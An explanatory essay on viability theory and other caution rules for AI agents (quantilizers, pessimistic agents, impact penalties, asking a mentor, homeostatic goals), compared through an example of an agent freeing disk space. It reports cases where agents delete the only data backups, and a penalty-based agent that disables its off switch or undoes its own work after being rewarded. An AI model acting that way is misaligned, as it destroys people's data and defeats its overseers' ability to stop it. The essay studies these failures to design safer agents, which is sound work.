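Natural resource managers have dealt with disputed failure sets for decades. Suppose a fish stock grows by 20% a year before fishing. Biologists want at least 500 tonnes to remain, and the fishing fleet needs to catch at least 120 tonnes a year. A stock of 550 tonnes satisfies both groups today. But if the fleet takes 120 tonnes each year, the stock falls to 540, 528 and 514 tonnes, then drops below 500 in the fourth year. The viability kernel starts at 600 tonnes, where growth equals the catch.

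The calculation shows both groups what their demands imply, but it can't determine how much the fleet deserves. The stock would have to start at 750 tonnes if the fleet insisted on 150, while the present stock would be enough if it accepted 100.

Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2023) note that viability theory can combine constraints from people with different points of view without tying them directly to profit. *Ecoviability for ecosystem-based fisheries management* (2017) applied the approach to models of four fisheries in South America, the Pacific, Europe and Australia, with ecological, social and economic constraints. Continuing existing practices carried fairly high risks, and strategies designed to satisfy all the constraints reduced them considerably. The gains were smaller where regulation was already strict.

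Climate researchers have used a similar method. *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, by Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, sets "guardrails" for the climate, which can be physical thresholds, such as the point at which a major Atlantic current system would be disrupted, or judgements about what people should have to tolerate. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, explains that such studies first choose the impacts to avoid and then work out which emissions are compatible with avoiding them. Some also add limits that exclude unacceptable climate policies. If the limits are too strict, no emissions path satisfies them all, and people have to decide which one to relax.

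Some writers on AI alignment propose something similar for very capable AI systems. Designers would have such a system preserve the conditions people need to keep working out what is good, instead of giving it a final theory of the good. These conditions include independent institutions, a minimum level of welfare, a variety of values and the ability to reverse large decisions. In viability terms, the system would keep society in states from which people can still change course.

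Viability is attractive as a rule because people who disagree about goals may still agree on limits, as the biologists and the fishing fleet can. But in a fishery, someone can measure the stock, and the limited number of parties can meet again next year. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether courts are independent or a population still governs itself. A system that optimised a crude measure might preserve elections that no longer decided anything.

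The constraints could also protect the wrong things. Someone listing essential institutions in 1800 might have included slavery. As safeguards, the proposals protect people's ability to change the rules and keep the list of fixed constraints short. This leaves open who would enforce the list. To guarantee the constraints, a system would need to be strong enough to stop any person or government from breaking them, which is the kind of power the constraints are meant to prevent.

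## Other rules of caution on the same problem

Researchers have proposed several other general rules for agents that might do irreversible harm. Most need no failure set, which makes them attractive for jobs where nobody can write one down. The rules rely on different information, so they can lead to different choices in the same situation.

### Freeing disk space

Suppose an agent has to free space on a server with an ageing disk. It has logs of what people did in the same job, and its designers measure the value of an action by the gigabytes it frees:

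| Action | Share of logged decisions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | 18% | 0 |
| Delete temporary files | 60% | 5 |
| Compress an archive | 2% | 8 |
| Delete the old backups | 20% | 10 |

The old backups are the only copies of the company's data apart from those on the disk. The other three actions are harmless. An agent that only maximises value deletes the backups.

Under a viability rule, the failure set contains the states in which the data are lost. If the designers count disk failure as a possible disturbance, deleting the backups is not viable, so the agent compresses the archive. If they leave it out, the agent deletes the backups. A familiarity constraint with a threshold of 5% forbids the harmless compression and allows the deletion.

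### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that tries to do well without looking too hard for the best action. The agent, called a *q-quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

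With q = 20%, backup deletions make up the entire top fifth of the logged decisions, so the agent always deletes the backups. With q = 50%, the top half consists of backup deletions (20% of all logged decisions), compression (2%) and temporary file deletions (28%), so the agent deletes the backups 40% of the time.

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative,

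expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

This holds even for costs nobody has thought of. *When to use quantilization* explains that no other rule with the same limit on each action's probability achieves higher expected utility, because the quantilizer gives the best actions all the probability the limit allows. A KL penalty, by contrast, limits only the average divergence from the base model.

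The disk example reaches the bound exactly. Suppose the disk has a 1 in 20 chance of failing before the next backup, and losing the data is as bad as 1,000 gigabytes are good. Each deletion then has an expected harm of 50. People delete the backups in a fifth of cases, so their average harm is 10. The average is 20 for the 50% quantilizer and 50 for the 20% one. Since deletion has the highest value, no choice of q makes the agent delete the backups less often than people do.

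The cost bound also assumes that the effects missing from the utility function are all harmful. *When to use quantilization* points out that if they can also be hugely beneficial, the base distribution may look acceptable only because its hidden harms and benefits cancel out. A quantilizer might then keep the harms and lose the benefits, so only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. According to the post, this is the realistic case for fully general, autonomous tasks, the kind an open-ended agent would do.

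Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. If an agent makes ten decisions in a row with q = 50%, some sequences of actions become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as in the logs. If the harms from separate decisions add up, the factor stays at 2, but harm often comes from a combination of steps, such as a large payment split into small ones. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead quantilizes over whole policies, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

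It is also unclear whether quantilizers are worth building. The obvious way to build one is to draw many samples from a model that imitates people and keep the best, which takes about 100 samples per decision for q = 1%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this takes a lot of computation and that any power the quantilizer gains over the underlying model brings a matching increase in danger. In a discussion of risk-averse AI in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one of the proposal's authors calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

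### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that plans for the worst case it finds plausible. It assigns probabilities to many *world-models*, each a complete hypothesis about what follows from its actions and what reward they bring. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a level β, and then follows the policy

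π = argmax over policies of ( min over these models of the expected return ).

Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to a model in which the disk is healthy and 5% to one in which it fails before the next backup, with a reward of −1,000 for losing the data. At β = 0.90, the agent considers only the healthy-disk model and deletes the backups. At β = 0.96, it considers both models and compresses the archive. If it also considered it plausible that compression would corrupt the archive, it would delete temporary files instead, since the logs contain plenty of evidence about those.

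Pessimism protects against a wrong model, but not against bad luck that the model already includes. If the agent is sure that the disk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, deleting the backups has an expected return of about 9.9, compared with 8 for compression, so the agent deletes them at any β. A viability rule that covers disk failure forbids the deletion, however unlikely the failure is.

A pessimistic agent tends to avoid anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it defer to a mentor, and make it more likely to defer when the mentor might earn much more reward than it would. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

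Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E within a chosen class of complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause E for the first time. The proof uses a hypothetical double of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. The agent can't tell the two apart from experience before E happens, as with the program variants in the later theorem of Cohen and colleagues about imitators. As long as the double is among the models the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

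The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability that the agent initially gave the double. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound at 1% requires a β of 0.99999999.

The theorem doesn't protect the backups, because people have already deleted backups many times. Even if the company has never lost its data, the theorem doesn't cover that loss, because it applies to actions that themselves cause the event, and here a disk failure would cause it later. The agent also doesn't have to copy its mentor's restraint. Cohen and Hutter show that if a mentor tosses a coin to choose between a good and a mediocre action, the agent learns to pick the good one more than half the time at any β. This is desirable when the reward is right, but it means the agent may delete backups more often than its mentor did.

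The results assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make that nearly certain by including every computable world, but then no real computer can do the calculation.

### Impact penalties

An *impact penalty* charges the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the agent's reward a penalty λ × d, where λ is a weight and d measures how far the actual state s is from a baseline state s′. Their measure is *relative reachability*:

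d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max{ R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0 }.

R(x, y) is the agent's ability to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is certain to succeed and 0 if it can't. The penalty is therefore the average loss of options.

Suppose the server has eight possible states, since the temporary files may be present or gone, the archive may be compressed or not, and the backups may be present or gone. Compression carries no penalty because the agent can undo it. If nobody can recreate deleted files, deleting the backups makes four of the eight states unreachable, which carries a penalty of λ/2. The agent then gets 10 − λ/2 for deleting the backups and 8 for compression, so it chooses compression only if λ is above 4.

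Deleting the temporary files also makes four states unreachable, so it carries the same penalty. If there were no archive to compress, no value of λ would make the agent prefer deleting the temporary files to deleting the backups. With λ above 20, it would ask a person. The measure counts lost options regardless of which ones matter, and if designers give some states more weight, they again have to specify what they care about.

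Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a constraint because some tasks require irreversible actions. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid making an omelette, whatever the reward. The viability rule is less strict because it allows any irreversible step that doesn't lead to a failure. But it treats all doomed states alike, whereas relative reachability gives the agent a reason to break one vase instead of a hundred.

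The choice of baseline can create new problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that nobody eats it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, it may undo its own work after collecting the reward, for example by saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and following both options into the future to catch delayed effects.

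Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a related penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |,

where Qᵢ is the best return the agent could get on goal i after the action. They scale this by the total the agent could get after doing nothing, then multiply it by λ. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that the ability to pursue one goal often goes with the ability to pursue others.

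Unlike relative reachability, this penalty also applies when the agent gains ability. Turner and colleagues want to penalize an agent that avoids a shutdown for the ability it keeps. But free disk space makes many other goals easier, so the penalty would also apply when the agent in the example does its job.

The simplest version of their agent still disabled its off switch. It had two steps to do so, and the penalty compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. With staying on as the only auxiliary goal and their usual discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing the action with longer stretches of inaction, which requires a model of the environment.

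Designers also have to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts it automatically during use. λ rises after a harmful outcome and falls after harmless ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. This method suits harms that a company can survive repeatedly, but not the loss of its only database.

### Asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. The agent tries to predict what the mentor would do. It asks for help when the mentor has never chosen the predicted action in a situation within a set distance of the current one, and it also asks at random now and then. It uses each answer as an example for later decisions.

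The disk logs can serve as the mentor's past answers. In 50 decisions, people deleted backups ten times and compressed an archive once. An agent about to compress an archive probably finds no similar example and asks the mentor, while an agent about to delete the backups finds several and goes ahead.

The mathematics depends on an assumption called *local generalisation*. If x and x′ are two situations, then using the mentor's action for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most

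L × distance between x and x′,

for some constant L. Like the smoothness assumption behind the Mars rover's exploration, this is hard to justify for software. It fails, for example, if people deleted old backups only when another copy existed and the distance measure ignores other copies.

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation alone is not enough. They divide situations into many small sections and let the safe action vary independently from one section to the next. An agent that asks its mentor less and less often never gets an answer for most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but over time the agent becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

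The result is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the absence of catastrophes. As the number of decisions T grows, the total gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of decisions on which the agent asks the mentor. But both can shrink very slowly. With n numbers describing each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Without constants and logarithms, the bound is 100,000 questions in a million decisions for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10.

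*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards where mistakes can be permanent. In one example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't work out which is which by reasoning alone. It needs recoverable errors, prior knowledge or outside help. A viability filter depends on prior knowledge, in the form of its model.

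Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so they don't protect the data if the mentor habitually deletes the only backups.

### Homeostatic goals

The rules so far leave the agent wanting as much free space as possible. A *homeostatic goal* has a target, and exceeding it is as bad as falling short. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes agents with several such goals and a score of the form

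score = − sum over goals i of wᵢ (xᵢ − tᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the present level of something, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is a weight. Because the deviations are squared, one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones, so the agent attends to whichever goal is furthest off. Once every goal is close to its target, the agent has little reason to do anything more.

If the target is 5 gigabytes of freed space, deleting the temporary files scores 0, compression scores −9 and deleting the backups scores −25, so the agent deletes the temporary files. But if the job needs 10 gigabytes, deleting the backups scores best again. The designers could add a second goal, with weight w, of keeping one set of backups. Deleting the backups then scores −w and compression scores −4, so the agent spares the backups if w is above 4. As with an impact penalty, a large enough need for space can outweigh that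 protection.

Ashby's limits on body temperature are the points beyond which an organism dies, while a homeostatic goal pulls the temperature towards the middle of the range. Such a goal limits what the agent seeks, but not the actions it may take to get it. An agent that needs to free only 5 gigabytes could still do so through an irreversible action if none of its goals covers the damage.

Pihlakas argues that homeostatic agents should be easier to interrupt, because they expect their targets to change and have no endless task to protect, but the post offers no experiments to test this. Pihlakas also warns that an impossible target can take up all of an agent's attention, since it always remains the furthest from being met. An agent with an overly strong safety goal might also spend unlimited resources checking that it is safe. Such excessive checking could also affect a viability rule if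 the agent itself has to prove that its actions are viable.

### Combining the rules with viability

The rules require different things from designers, so one can sometimes make up for what another lacks:

| Rule | Result in the disk example | What designers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Viability, allowing for disk failure | Compresses the archive | A failure set and a model of what can go wrong |
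| Familiarity threshold of 5% | Deletes the backups | Logs in which common actions are safe |
| Quantilizer, top 20% | Deletes the backups | Logs whose average harm is tolerable even five times over |
| Quantilizer, top 50% | Deletes the backups 40% of the time | Logs whose average harm is tolerable even twice over |
| Pessimism, β = 0.96 | Compresses the archive | World-models that include the true one |
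| Relative reachability, λ above 4 | Compresses the archive | A baseline and a penalty weight |
| Asking when unfamiliar | Asks about compression but not about the backups | A safe mentor and a measure of similarity |
| Homeostatic goal of 5 gigabytes | Deletes the temporary files | The right amount of everything that matters |

Asking for help is probably the rule that combines best with viability. When the filter can't show that an action is viable, the agent can fall back on asking a person, provided that waiting is safe (for example, that the disk won't fill up in the meantime). The filter should check the person's answer too, because the person may share the bad habits recorded in the logs. Using the filter to decide when to ask also removes the weakness of asking only when something is unfamiliar, since the agent would ask about a familiar deletion if the filter couldn't show that the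 data would survive.

Quantilizing can limit harms that are missing from the failure set, but only if the agent removes the non-viable actions first. Without the backup deletions, which are a fifth of the logged decisions, the log is 22.5% asking, 75% deleting temporary files and 2.5% compressing. A 20% quantilizer then compresses the archive 12.5% of the time and otherwise deletes temporary files. The expected damage from any overlooked harm is at most 6.25 times what the people in the logs caused, because removing the backup deletions can raise the average damage by a factor of 1.25 and quantilizing can raise it by another factor of 5. If the agent filters only after quantilizing, the quantilizer always selects deleting the backups, and the filter always blocks it.

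An impact penalty can also work inside the viability kernel, where it discourages needless damage that nobody listed as a failure. Turner and colleagues expect their penalty to be compatible with other safety methods for learning agents. However, it penalizes gains in ability, so it may discourage an agent from making an extra backup, which would make later actions safer. Relative reachability avoids this because it penalizes only losses.

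Pessimism is more useful for building the filter than for choosing among the actions it allows. Designers could compute a kernel that is valid under every world-model the agent finds plausible. The filter should then also guard against the worst outcome within each model, because averaging over outcomes would again hide the small known risk of disk failure.

Homeostatic goals give an agent less reason to propose actions that the filter must block. An agent that stops freeing disk space at 5 gigabytes has no reason to keep proposing the backup deletion, so errors near the edge of the kernel matter less often. Pihlakas allows for hard constraints that take priority over all other goals, but warns that they can cause extreme losses in whatever has lower priority. This favours limiting the failure set to a few harms that no amount of disk space could justify, and using homeostatic goals for everything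 the agent may reasonably trade off.
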